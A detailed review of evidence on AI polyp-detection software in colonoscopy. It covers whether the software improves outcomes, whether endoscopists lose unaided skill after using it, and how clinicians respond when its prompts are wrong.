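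Barkun and colleagues argue that trial protocols keep endoscopists engaged with CADe, whereas everyday use depends on how much each endoscopist trusts it. This could explain why an average benefit shrinks in practice. Trust could also affect missed lesions, since an endoscopist who keeps searching independently should be more likely to catch what the software leaves unmarked than one who waits for its prompts. The interviews did not test this, because nobody measured what the interviewees found or missed.

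Other evidence fits the theory only partly. Endoscopists at Stanford used the software in nearly every examination, so switching it off cannot explain the result there, although they could still have ignored the boxes. In the VA study, the effect did not vary with years of experience. If most late-career VA endoscopists had abandoned CADe, making it available should have helped their patients less. Thirteen interviews are enough to identify different ways of working, but not to establish how common each is at a given career stage. Barkun and colleagues call their findings preliminary and ask for larger studies.

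The theory also implies that average results could hide harm to some patients. If CADe helps endoscopists who use it as a backup but worsens detection by those who wait for its boxes, the overall ADR could rise while some patients receive a worse examination. HCPLive's *Research on AI Use in Colonoscopies Produces Mixed Results* quotes an editorial by Shung that also attributes the weaker real-world results partly to clinicians' behaviour outside trials.

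### Later adenomas and cancers

If CADe reduces misses, patients should have fewer advanced adenomas at their next colonoscopy. Lui, Ko and colleagues (2025), in *Surveillance findings in high-risk patients after baseline computer-assisted detection colonoscopy*, looked for this at a Hong Kong hospital. The patients all had high-risk growths at their first colonoscopy and returned for a second an average of 28 months later. Endoscopists performed the second without CADe, whether or not the first had used it, so the software could not influence what they found.

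A later examination found advanced adenomas in 6 of 54 patients whose first examination had used CADe (11.1%) and in 26 of 108 whose first examination had not (24.1%). The lower rate with CADe is encouraging, but the numbers are small and the hospital had not assigned patients to CADe at random.

The way the researchers matched patients may also exaggerate the benefit, because they paired people with similar numbers of adenomas found at the first examination. If CADe finds a larger share of the adenomas present, a patient with three found using CADe probably had fewer in total than a patient with three found without it. The CADe group may therefore have been less prone to developing adenomas from the start, regardless of how many the first examination missed.

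Evidence on cancer itself is only beginning to appear. *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (GI & Hepatology News, 2026) reports an analysis of US health records, led by Muhammad Ali Butt, in which the rate of interval cancer after AI-assisted colonoscopy was nearly half the rate under earlier practice. If each extra point of ADR lowers the risk by 3%, as in the study cited by Jain and colleagues, ADR would have to rise by about 23 points to halve the risk, far more than it rose with CADe in the VA or in the Italian and Danish trials. Other improvements in care, differences between patients or shorter follow-up in the more recent group could account for part of the lower rate.

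A trial that began in March 2026 should provide stronger evidence on later findings by testing whether CADe reduces progression to advanced polyps or interval cancer between two colonoscopies. Syfrah lists a target of 592 participants and an end date about five years after the start. Interval cancers are so rare that a trial of this size will probably have to rely on advanced polyps.

### Two readings of the same evidence

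Professional societies agree that CADe increases adenoma detection but differ on whether to recommend it. In March 2025, the AGA made no recommendation for or against it. GastroScholar's *AI in Colonoscopy Quality* (2026) attributes this to uncertainty about long-term benefits that matter to patients. According to heise online, the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ESGE) issued a weak recommendation in favour of CADe the same year.

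The disagreement is largely about how much to infer from ADR. Removing more adenomas should prevent some cancers, and even small ones can grow. But most of the additional adenomas are tiny, many would never become dangerous, and finding more of them can lead to earlier repeat colonoscopies. A society could therefore reasonably favour CADe because it trusts the link between ADR and cancer, or wait for evidence that CADe reduces cancers.

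Both statements came before the VA results, which led the VA to buy the software for all its hospitals. Those results counter the objection that CADe raises ADR only in controlled trials, but AGA's concern about long-term benefit remains because the study could not determine whether the additional adenomas would have led to cancer.

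## Unaided detection after routine AI use

Many CADe trials compare the same endoscopists' examinations with and without the software. If regular use makes endoscopists worse at unaided detection, those trials overstate the software's benefit, and patients examined without it fare worse than they would have before the hospital installed it. A Polish study found a marked decline in unaided detection within months, but studies in Japan and Norway found no decline.

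### The Polish before-and-after study

Budzyń and colleagues studied diagnostic colonoscopies at four Polish centres taking part in a randomised trial of CADe in cancer screening. Between 25 November and 14 December 2021, the centres installed ENDO-AID, a detection system made by Olympus. The system then turned on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others, so endoscopists alternated between working with and without it. The researchers compared unaided examinations from roughly the three months before installation with those from the three months after. They excluded each centre's first 100 examinations after installation to give endoscopists time to get used to the software.

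The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

| Unaided examinations | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 |
| ADR | 28.4% (226) | 22.4% (145) |
| APC | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Adenomas per patient with at least one | 1.91 | 1.92 |
| Advanced adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Colonoscopies in which a cancer was found | 6 | 8 |

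The adenoma detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. Adjusted for the patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower after AI was introduced (odds ratio 0.69, confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

Budzyń and colleagues, who report the decline in unaided detection, also report that the adenoma detection rate with the AI switched on was 25.3% (186 of 734). That is higher than the unaided rate in the same months but lower than the rate before the centres had any AI, though neither difference is statistically clear. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy did not change, so if endoscopists did miss more, they probably missed mainly the smaller and less dangerous adenomas. News reports tend to cover only the decline. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), for example, presents the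 study as showing how quickly AI tools can erode human abilities.

The decline was also very uneven. The figures for each centre after AI follow from the totals in the article.

| | ADR before AI | ADR after AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 points |
| Centre 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 points |
| Centre 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 points |
| Centre 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 points |

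The two centres with the highest initial detection rates account for about four-fifths of the overall decline. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high result to be followed by a more ordinary one. The pattern is similar when they divide the endoscopists by sex. The detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% for the five women and from 25.2% to 22.4% for the 14 men. Regression to the mean can explain why the highest rates fell furthest, but it doesn't easily explain why the average fell, because the centres that started low should have risen.

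Rajiv Bhuta, a gastroenterologist interviewed by GI & Hepatology News, points out that the endoscopists contributed an average of fewer than 100 examinations each, and that his own adenoma detection rate (ADR) could vary by 8% or more by chance in such a small sample. Individual rates in the study could vary even more, because the average endoscopist performed only 42 unaided examinations before AI and 34 after. An individual's ADR could easily change by 20 points by chance. This makes the individual results nearly useless, although most of them went down and only four endoscopists improved. It matters much less for the overall result, because chance variation between individuals largely averages out.

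### Whether the patients changed

A more serious problem is that the researchers compared patients from different months without randomly assigning them to either period. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers differences between these groups a major concern. Patients in the second period were slightly younger (median age 59 instead of 62), which would lower ADR, but more of them were men (45% instead of 38%), which would raise it. The adjustment divided patients only into those under 60 and those 60 or over, so it could not fully correct for age.

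The national screening programme also stopped on 1 January 2022, two and a half to five weeks after the centres installed the AI. Since the researchers left out the first 100 examinations at each centre, most of the "after" examinations must have taken place during the suspension. The study therefore cannot separate the effect of AI from that of the suspension. Budzyń and colleagues say the suspension let the centres take more diagnostic patients from their waiting lists. Diagnostic examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. Patients from a waiting list may have had fewer adenomas than those seen earlier. The recorded reasons for referral changed little, but the reason was unknown for more than a third of patients in both periods.

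Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggests that the extra work could have lowered detection by making endoscopists tired or rushed. That is possible, but if diagnostic patients took the places of screening patients, the total workload may have risen much less than the figures imply. The four centres also contributed 197, 198, 199 and 201 of the earlier examinations, which is surprisingly even for separate clinics that were supposed to include every eligible patient. If each centre had stopped at about 200, part of the apparent rise would come from how the researchers collected records. Zhou notes that the article does not describe patient selection in detail.

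The AI-assisted examinations provide a rough check on whether the patients changed. Budzyń and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which ENDO-AID raised ADR by about 20% in relative terms. If the patients and endoscopists had stayed the same, a gain of that size would have raised ADR from the earlier unaided rate of 28.4% to about 34%, but the observed rate with AI was only 25.3%. Fewer adenomas among the later patients could explain this, since a 20% gain on the later unaided rate of 22.4% gives about 27%, which is close to the observed figure. A decline in the endoscopists' performance could produce the same numbers, but only if it also affected their AI-assisted examinations.

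Another hint comes from the average number of adenomas found in patients who had at least one. If endoscopists had missed more adenomas of every kind, this average should have fallen too, because some patients with three adenomas would now appear to have two. If the number of patients falls by the same proportion with each additional adenoma, enough extra misses to lower ADR by a fifth would reduce the average from 1.91 to about 1.6. The actual figure was 1.92, as one would expect if fewer of the later patients had any adenomas and those who did were much like the earlier ones. The evidence is weak because the confidence interval only just includes a fall to 1.6 and the real distribution may be different.

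Endoscopists found advanced adenomas at the same rate in both periods. This is some evidence against the explanation that the later patients were healthier, because healthier patients should have had fewer advanced adenomas. But there were only about 50 in the first period and 40 in the second, too few to rule out a difference of a fifth. The study therefore can't establish whether the later patients were healthier or the endoscopists had become worse at finding adenomas without AI.

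### Lost skill or lower effort

Even if the endoscopists really did find fewer adenomas, this would not show that they had lost any ability. They may have been just as capable but less careful on days without AI.

Budzyń and colleagues propose a mechanism that mostly involves reduced effort, although their title uses the word "deskilling". They suggest that clinicians who rely on AI become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they have to decide without it. Two of them told GI & Hepatology News that the results point to "a genuine change in behavior". Bhuta similarly compares the endoscopist to a driver who pays less attention in a car with self-driving features.

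The amount of exposure to AI also makes lost skill an unlikely explanation. The 734 examinations with AI come to about 39 per endoscopist, although this excludes the first examinations after installation and any screening patients. During the same months, the Polish endoscopists performed nearly as many diagnostic examinations without AI, so they went only a day or so at a time without practice. Osmani doubts that someone with more than 27 years of experience could lose skill in three months and suggests that habits may have changed instead. Lenharo describes a clearer case of lost skill in a group of accountants who had used an automated system continuously for more than a decade. When it was taken away, after years without practice, they no longer knew how to do several routine tasks.

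A third possibility is that endoscopists shift their effort between parts of the job, which van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call skill reallocation in a letter about the study. An endoscopist who can count on the boxes might spend less attention on scanning each frame and more on exposing the lining or judging what to do about a lesion. *Computer-Aided Detection in Colonoscopy* (2026), a commentary in a gastroenterology journal, presents a similar view. In the formula for the share found, e would rise while unaided h0 fell. This shift could benefit patients while the software is on, but ADR with AI should then be high. In Poland it was lower than before the software arrived, so there is no sign that patients gained from any reallocation.

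The explanations predict different things, so better data could distinguish them.

| What to measure | If skill has declined | If effort has declined |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on a test with recorded polyps, before and after months of AI use | Lower afterwards | Unchanged, because people try hard in a test |
| Withdrawal time and the amount of lining exposed in unaided examinations | Could stay the same | Likely to fall |
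| Polyps the endoscopist looked at but did not recognise | More of them | Little change, unless endoscopists look less carefully |
| ADR week by week after AI arrives | Gradual decline as exposure grows | Possibly an early drop |
| Unaided ADR after the AI has gone for good | Slow recovery with practice | Quick recovery |

Budzyń and colleagues had no withdrawal times, which would have been the easiest of these measures to collect. They did have the date of each examination, so they could look for a gradual decline, though 648 examinations over about three months would give only a rough picture.

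None of these measurements is decisive alone. Troya and colleagues' experiment suggests that people may search less widely while AI boxes are displayed. An endoscopist might also develop this habit and keep it when the software is off, even if they are still diligent and able to recognise polyps. Eye-tracking during unaided examinations, before and after months of AI use, could reveal such a habit.

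### Whether AI makes control groups look worse

In most randomised trials, the control group is supposed to represent ordinary colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues conclude that it represents something worse if the endoscopists also use AI regularly and this lowers their unaided detection. In the Polish data, detection with AI in the second period (25.3%) was higher than unaided detection in the same period (22.4%) but lower than unaided detection in the first period (28.4%), so AI looks helpful in one comparison and useless or harmful in the other.

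The effect could in principle be large. Zhou cites a meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials in which ADR was 44.7% with CADe and 36.7% without it. If exposure to AI had lowered the control rate by a fifth, as it may have in Poland, the true rate for ordinary colonoscopy would be about 46.5%, and the whole benefit of CADe would disappear. But this assumes that every trial's endoscopists had used AI enough to become worse without it. Zhou argues that the hypothesis is hard to support without checking whether each trial's control-group endoscopists had been exposed to AI.

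The VA study largely avoids the problem because its control hospitals did not receive the software. Calafiore (2026) reports in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* that the study compared 269 endoscopists at hospitals that had CADe with 547 at hospitals that did not. Dominitz and colleagues found that ADR rose at the hospitals given CADe and barely changed at the others. A decline in unaided skill cannot explain that gain, but it might account for part of the larger gains in trials where the same endoscopists worked in both groups.

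### Three years of alternating rooms in Yokohama

The Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), followed endoscopists at a hospital in Yokohama from January 2021 to December 2023. The hospital had CADe in half of its endoscopy rooms and divided patients equally between rooms with and without it. The researchers then matched patients on characteristics that affect ADR, such as age, sex, bowel preparation and the reason for the examination. This left 4,712 patients, half of them examined with CADe.

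*Impact of Computer-Aided Detection on Endoscopists' Learning Curve for Adenoma Detection*, a conference abstract on the same study by Misawa, Kudo and colleagues (2025), reports an ADR of 40.5% with CADe and 32.4% without it. Endoscopists found sessile serrated lesions in 6.9% of patients with CADe and 4.5% without it, and advanced adenomas in 4.1% and 4.7%, respectively. The difference in advanced adenomas could easily be due to chance.

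To see whether unaided detection changed, the researchers used cumulative summation, which tracks performance with a running score that moves one way after each success and the other way after each failure. The steps are sized so that the score shows whether someone is doing better or worse than a chosen standard. In this study a lower score was better, and the researchers checked it after every 50 colonoscopies. They analysed endoscopists whose ADR before CADe was at least 25% separately from those whose ADR was lower.

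In unaided examinations, high detectors' scores fell below the line for acceptable performance, which means they did better than the standard. Low detectors' scores stayed between the limits for acceptable and unacceptable performance. Okumura and colleagues conclude that unaided detection did not decline over time.

*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial published with the study, overstates the result by calling it the first robust evidence that long-term use does not deskill endoscopists. A score between the two limits is inconclusive, so the method showed neither a decline among low detectors nor good evidence against one. High detectors who started well above a fixed standard could lose some ability and still beat it. If unaided ADR dropped soon after the software arrived, as it seems to have done in Poland, it could then have stayed steady at the lower level for the next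 three years. A comparison with unaided ADR before 2021 would test for deskilling better than the trend afterwards.

Endoscopists may also have improved with three more years of experience, which could mask some harm caused by the software. According to the editorial, the research team included developers of the CADe system, and all the data came from one hospital. But regression to the mean should have lowered the high detectors' rates, so their good results are somewhat more impressive than they look. The study is reasonable evidence against a large and growing loss of ability among good endoscopists who alternate between CADe and unaided work.

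Everyone in the Polish study had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and the researchers did not find that experience made a clear difference to the decline. The editorial also says, mistakenly, that the decline was greatest among less experienced endoscopists.

### A dispute about cancers in the Yokohama data

In their letter *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), Henry and East point out that endoscopists found more high-grade adenomas (those with the most abnormal cells) and more than twice the rate of invasive cancers in the group without CADe. They suggest that the software distracts endoscopists with trivial lesions at the expense of important ones. If so, the steady unaided results would be less reassuring than they seem, because the problem would lie in the examinations with AI.

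The Yokohama team's *Reply to Henry and East* lists high-grade adenomas at 4.6% (79 cases) without CADe and 3.0% (72 cases) with it, and invasive cancers at 1.8% (31 cases) and 0.7% (16 cases). These percentages cannot be shares of patients in both groups, because each group had 2,356 patients and 31 cancers would be 1.3% of them, not 1.8%. They fit much better as shares of all the lesions found. CADe helps endoscopists find more small lesions, so the share that are cancers will fall even if they find every cancer.

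The counts are a fairer comparison. The difference between 79 and 72 high-grade adenomas could easily be chance. The difference between 31 and 16 cancers is harder to attribute to chance, but its P value of roughly 0.04 is far weaker evidence than the 0.001 that Henry and East cite. According to the reply, the cancers measured 20.6 mm on average. A box around a fold is unlikely to make an endoscopist overlook something that large, so a difference between the patients is the more plausible explanation.

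### Before, during and after CADe in Norway

The Norwegian study is the only one of the three that took the software away. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists at three clinics from November 2021 to June 2025. Each worked without CADe, then with the CADe system GI Genius, then without it again, aiming for at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. Seven were relatively inexperienced, with 100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies, and six had performed more. The analysis covers 5,013 examinations.

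The outcome was the share of examinations in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Norway's quality registry uses this measure because it does not require a laboratory result.

| | Before CADe | With CADe | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% of 678 | 39.5% of 651 | 36.3% of 476 |
| Experienced endoscopists | 28.3% of 1,075 | 26.7% of 1,088 | 27.2% of 1,045 |

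The inexperienced endoscopists found more with CADe (adjusted odds ratio 1.43, confidence interval 1.11 to 1.84). After its removal, their performance did not clearly differ from the start (1.03, 0.79 to 1.34). The experienced endoscopists showed no significant change in either phase, and their odds ratio after removal was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12). Pedersen and colleagues had expected a lasting improvement in both groups, but they found no lasting improvement or deskilling in either.

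Both confidence intervals exclude a fall as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69. But the Polish interval extends to 0.89, so a smaller loss would be compatible with both studies. Individual results also varied widely. One experienced endoscopist went from 36.1% before CADe to 28.5% after it, and another from 14.3% to 27.7%. With so few endoscopists, real losses in some and real gains in others could offset each other in the average.

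The study is a weaker test for the experienced group than its size suggests. CADe did not raise their detection while it was on, and Pedersen and colleagues think some may have been reluctant to use it effectively. Any who largely ignored the boxes had little chance to become dependent on them. The inexperienced group benefited from the boxes, so the absence of a decline after removal is more informative for them. However, three of them performed only 14, 17 and 25 examinations in the last phase. The group had also gained more than a year of general experience since the first phase, which could have offset some loss.

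### Why the results may differ

| | Poland | Yokohama | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of CADe | On some days, for about three months | In half the rooms, for three years | In one phase, then none |
| Unaided examinations studied | Between AI-assisted ones | Between AI-assisted ones | After removal |
| Compared with | Unaided examinations before AI | A performance standard | Unaided examinations before AI |
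| Outcome | ADR | ADR | Polyps of at least 5 mm |
| Unaided detection | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | No decline over time | 29.7% before, 30.0% after |

Pedersen and colleagues attribute the difference between Poland and Norway mainly to timing. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Any harm might therefore disappear once the software is gone. This would fit reduced effort better than lost skill, because someone who had only relaxed could become careful again fairly quickly. However, the average Norwegian examination after removal took place four to six months later than the average one with CADe, which might be long enough to recover a skill too.

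The same explanation does not fit Yokohama, where endoscopists also alternated between CADe and unaided work, for much longer, but showed no decline. Perhaps they adapted after the first few months, or any early drop came before the study could show it. The simplest explanation is that much of the Polish decline came from a change in patients, which would mean the other studies do not contradict it.

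Most of the additional adenomas found with CADe are under 5 mm. If Polish endoscopists became less careful, they probably missed adenomas of that size. The Norwegian study did not count polyps that small, so it could have failed to detect the same decline, although a decline confined to tiny polyps would be less worrying.

The Polish study left sessile serrated lesions out of ADR. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues agree that the loss in detection could be greater for these lesions because finding them takes more mental effort. In Norway, the researchers counted these lesions if they were large enough but did not report them separately.

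The disagreement does not seem to come from rival research groups, since Yuichi Mori is an author of the Polish and Norwegian studies and of the Yokohama abstract. He told Lenharo that more studies are needed to confirm deskilling and that it has no established solution. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, calls the evidence inconsistent.

### Endoscopists who learn with AI

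Trainees may never acquire a skill that their seniors might lose. In another letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov argue that trainees who wait for the AI's boxes may not develop the search patterns of good endoscopists. A box often appears before the endoscopist would have noticed the polyp, so it can deprive a trainee of the chance to find it.

But AI prompts can also help trainees learn to recognise polyps. In the experiment by Ahmad and colleagues, trainees had looked at most of the polyps they missed but had not recognised them. A box around such a polyp gives a trainee immediate feedback that they would not get when searching alone.

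The best results so far come from a Polish-led study, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*. It compared six endoscopists, some trained with CADe and some without, across 6,000 patients. In their later independent work, those trained with CADe had an ADR 5.3 percentage points higher (confidence interval 2.9 to 7.6). Their detection rate for sessile lesions was also 5.4 points higher, and their withdrawals took 0.8 minutes longer on average.

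These intervals are narrow because there were so many patients, but the comparison is between only six endoscopists. One or two unusually good endoscopists in the CADe group could produce the whole difference. The longer withdrawals suggest that this group worked more carefully, which may be a benefit of their training or a habit they already had. The result measures unaided skill only if CADe was off during the later examinations.

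The other studies give less reason to expect that trainees will learn from the boxes. In Norway, inexperienced endoscopists improved with CADe but kept no clear gain after it was removed. In Yokohama, high detectors seemed to improve in unaided work, but low detectors, who had the most to learn, did not. The Yokohama study excluded examinations by novices, so it cannot show how CADe affects them.

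A randomised experiment in another field shows that better performance with AI need not mean better learning. Lenharo reports that researchers at the AI company Anthropic asked 52 software engineers to complete a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, those who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The result may not carry over to colonoscopy, because an assistant that writes code does more of the user's work than CADe, which draws a box on the screen but leaves the endoscopist to judge what is in it. An equivalent experiment would randomly assign trainees to learn with or without CADe and then test them all without it.

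### The trial that would settle it

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each endoscopist would work for one period with AI and one without, in random order. No such trial appears to have reported results by December 2026. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review, found direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI only in the Polish study. It lists changes in patients, seasonal variation and trends over time as other possible explanations for that study's result.

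Such a trial would have to randomise endoscopists, because randomising patients does not control how much AI each endoscopist has used. Half would use CADe for the first several months, and half would work without it. Both groups would perform some unaided examinations on randomly chosen dates throughout the trial, and the researchers would compare only those. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, they would need about 820 unaided examinations in each group, and more to allow for differences between endoscopists. This is clearly feasible, since the Yokohama study analysed 2,356.

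Crossover trials are usually weakened by carry-over, when the effect of the first treatment persists into the second period and blurs the comparison. In a crossover trial of CADe, carry-over would be one of the outcomes measured. The first period would show whether endoscopists using CADe do worse without it than colleagues who have not yet started. After the groups swapped, the second period would show whether any loss persisted in those who had just stopped using CADe, and how quickly they recovered.

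## What clinicians do when the AI is wrong

Endoscopists whose unaided skill is intact can still make mistakes because of the software while using it. They may accept a wrong prompt (an error of commission) or overlook a lesion the software did not mark (an error of omission). To measure either kind of error, a study needs cases where the AI is known to be wrong and a comparison with unaided performance.

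Ordinary trials seldom show what endoscopists do when the AI is wrong. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, a review, cites a 39% increase in the removal of hyperplastic polyps, a usually harmless type, with AI. This does not show that endoscopists followed wrong prompts, because a hyperplastic polyp is still a polyp and a detection box around one is correct.

### Right and wrong advice about polyps

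In *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues (2022) measured how endoscopists respond to CADx, software that advises on the type of polyp they have found. Ten experts and 11 non-experts from five countries watched 504 videos, each showing one polyp, and judged whether it was an adenoma. In the first session, the software, GI Genius, only drew a box around the polyp. At least two weeks later, the endoscopists watched the same videos with the software's diagnosis also on screen.

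The researchers compared the software's diagnoses with laboratory results instead of planting errors. When endoscopists thought the software had given a definite answer, it was wrong about 15% of the time.

| Odds of a correct diagnosis, with advice relative to without | All | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | 3.48 | 3.22 | 3.65 |
| When the AI was wrong | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
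| All polyps | 1.39 | 1.15 | 1.61 |

Suppose an endoscopist working alone would correctly diagnose half of a group of polyps. With these odds ratios, right advice would raise that share to about 78%, and wrong advice would lower it to about 35%. Endoscopists were therefore less accurate with wrong advice than with none, although right advice influenced them more. Their overall accuracy rose from 76.8% to 80.2%.

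The endoscopists and the AI initially disagreed in 1,524 cases in which the AI seemed to give a definite answer. After seeing its advice, the endoscopists switched to the AI's diagnosis in 69% of these cases. They switched in 89% of cases when they thought the AI was very confident and in 28% when they thought it had very little confidence. Switching rates varied less with their own initial confidence, ranging between 60% and 74%.

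GI Genius did not display a confidence score, so the endoscopists inferred its confidence from how steadily it showed the same diagnosis. The AI was right in 91% of the cases where they rated its confidence very high and 67% of those where they rated it very low. However, they gave these ratings after seeing the advice, so some may have rated its confidence low because they had already decided to reject its answer. Some of the changes in diagnosis would also have happened without advice, since people do not always give the same diagnosis when they see a case twice.

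Reverberi and colleagues, who include an employee of the software's manufacturer, conclude that endoscopists with AI outperformed both endoscopists alone and the AI alone. The first comparison is sound, but the second depends on how one scores the AI's uncertain answers. If those answers count as errors, the AI's accuracy was 72.9% as the endoscopists interpreted its display, or 79.3% as an algorithm interpreted it. Leaving them out raises its accuracy to about 85%, which is higher than the endoscopists achieved with its help.

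Endoscopists also accept wrong diagnoses in live examinations. Dubois, Jalal and colleagues (2026), in *HUMAN-MACHINE INTERACTION IN OPTICAL POLYP DIAGNOSIS*, analysed 754 small polyps that endoscopists had assessed with CADx. Of the software's diagnoses that endoscopists accepted, 10.9% were wrong when the software called the polyp neoplastic (cancerous or able to become so) and 31.3% were wrong when it called the polyp hyperplastic. Wrongly calling a polyp hyperplastic is more dangerous, because a doctor who thinks a polyp is harmless may leave it in place. Calculating how often endoscopists catch the software's mistakes would also require the number of wrong diagnoses they rejected.

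### False boxes accepted and true boxes dismissed

In *Initial Responses to False Positives in AI-Supported Continuous Interactions*, van Berkel, Opie and colleagues (2022) showed 21 endoscopists in London 14 ten-second colonoscopy clips, some with deliberately wrong detection prompts. The participants were seven consultants, 11 doctors in specialist training and three nurses. A circle marked a polyp in six clips, and bubbles, mucus, wrinkled lining or a diverticulum (a small pouch in the bowel wall) in the other eight. Participants used a videogame controller to move forwards and backwards through the video, roughly as they would move an endoscope, and pressed a button to say whether the marked object was a polyp.

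Participants slowed down within half a second of a prompt appearing, whether it was true or false, but stayed slow for longer when it marked a polyp. Correct decisions took 19.4 seconds on average, and incorrect ones took 27.1 seconds. A long look at a prompt therefore does not reliably indicate that the endoscopist will judge it correctly, probably because people spend longest on the hardest cases.

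When the circle marked a real polyp, participants dismissed it 14.1% of the time. This gives a rough estimate of 0.86 for h1, the chance that a clinician accepts a correct mark. The worked example in the first part of this report assumed 0.95. With 0.86, clinicians in that example would miss about 77 more of every 1,000 lesions. If they stopped finding any unmarked lesions, they would miss only 22 or 23 more. Dismissing correct prompts could therefore reduce total detection much more than failing to catch the AI's misses.

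AHRQ PSNet's *Clinically missed cancer* (2015) summarises a mammography study in which radiologists ignored more than two-thirds of the software's prompts, although the software still helped them make fewer errors.

The London experiment cannot show whether false prompts caused errors of commission, because participants never judged the same clips without prompts. Troya and colleagues made that comparison, and their participants mistook normal lining for a polyp slightly more often with boxes. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* provides stronger evidence, from chest X-rays. The researchers made the AI report an abnormality in eight images without the disease. Radiologists wrongly called these images abnormal 51.4% of the time without AI and 80.5% to 86.0% of the time with it, depending on how the researchers presented the AI's result.

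The effect is large, but eight images are too few to establish its size. The confidence interval for the rate without AI runs from 19% to 82%. The images were also unusually difficult, since radiologists misjudged about half of them unaided. A false prompt on an obviously normal image would probably persuade fewer people.

Prompts may also influence readers' decisions about real screening images. In *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, readers were more likely to call a woman back for tests when the software had marked her mammogram, even among women without cancer. Larger marks on these normal mammograms were also associated with more recalls. However, normal tissue that resembles cancer may trigger a mark and independently worry the reader, so the association does not prove that the marks changed readers' decisions.

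A trial by Wang and colleagues, described by Van Berkel and colleagues, came close to testing wrong prompts in live colonoscopy. It randomly assigned 1,010 patients to real CADe or to a sham system trained to mark bubbles, folds and other normal features. ADR was higher with real CADe. This could mean that real CADe helped, that the sham boxes distracted endoscopists or gave them false reassurance, or both. A third group without any boxes would have separated these explanations. It would also have tested omission, because the sham system was not designed to mark polyps and endoscopists using it mostly had to find them without a correct prompt.

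### Cancers without a prompt

Errors of omission are harder to study than errors of commission. Van Berkel and colleagues left them out because a participant who presses a button for "polyp" may be looking at something else on the screen. Live recordings may also contain no AI misses, as Luo and colleagues found. The most detailed evidence therefore comes from mammogram experiments, in which most participants were not clinicians.

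Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017), in *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, ran five experiments with 24 people in each. The average age in each group was between 20 and 26. The researchers pasted pictures of real masses onto normal mammograms and taught participants to recognise the masses before testing them. In three of the experiments, they also added red boxes to imitate a detection aid. In those three, 60% of the cancers were inside a box, 20% were in an image with a box somewhere else, and 20% were in an image without a box. Participants knew that the aid could fail in both ways.

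In some versions, participants looked for a single type of cancer. In others, they looked for several cancerous and benign masses, which is closer to what radiologists do. The table gives the percentage of cancers they missed. The last column comes from experiments in which different people searched without the aid.

| | Inside a box | Box elsewhere | No box | No aid in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
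| One type of cancer, in 2% of images | 5.6% | 14.8% | 25.8% | 10.2% |
| One type of cancer, in 50% of images | 0.1% | 2.5% | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| Several masses, cancer in 2% of images | 3.0% | 24.4% | 16.3% | 20.0% |
| Several masses, cancer in 25% of images | 2.6% | 17.7% | 14.6% | 8.5% |

The first row is the clearest evidence of omission. Participants with the aid missed 25.8% of the cancers in images without a box, compared with 10.2% for those without the aid. The difference is fairly large, at about three-quarters of a standard deviation (d = 0.77). Kunar and colleagues attribute it to overreliance.

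They conclude more generally that people miss more cancers when an aid fails to mark them than when there is no aid, but the third row does not support this. When participants looked for several masses and cancers were rare, those with the aid missed 16.3% of unmarked cancers, compared with 20.0% for those without it. That difference could easily be due to chance, but it does not suggest that the aid did harm.

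Guessing complicates the comparison. Participants with the aid reported a mass in 32.2% of normal images without a box, whereas those with no aid did so in 13.1%. Someone who says "yes" more often will miss fewer cancers without searching any better. One simple correction assumes that people who have not seen the cancer say "yes" as often as they do for a normal image:

share really found = (share reported − false-call rate) / (1 − false-call rate)

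With this correction, participants missed about 24% of the unmarked cancers with the aid and 23% without it, so there is still no sign of omission. But d′, a common alternative from signal detection theory, suggests a poorer search with the aid. It measures how well people distinguish images with a cancer from those without, regardless of how readily they say "yes". Calculated from the group averages, it was about 1.4 with the aid and 2.0 without it. The experiment therefore cannot settle whether the aid made people overlook unmarked cancers.

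The harm from a box in the wrong place is clearer. Participants only had to say whether a mass was present, so anyone who mistook the boxed tissue for a mass was credited with finding the cancer elsewhere in the image. They reported a mass in 47.0% of normal images that contained a box. Correcting for these false positives raises the share of cancers missed in images with a misplaced box from 24.4% to about 46%. The exact figure depends on the assumption about guessing, but the true rate is probably well above 24.4%.

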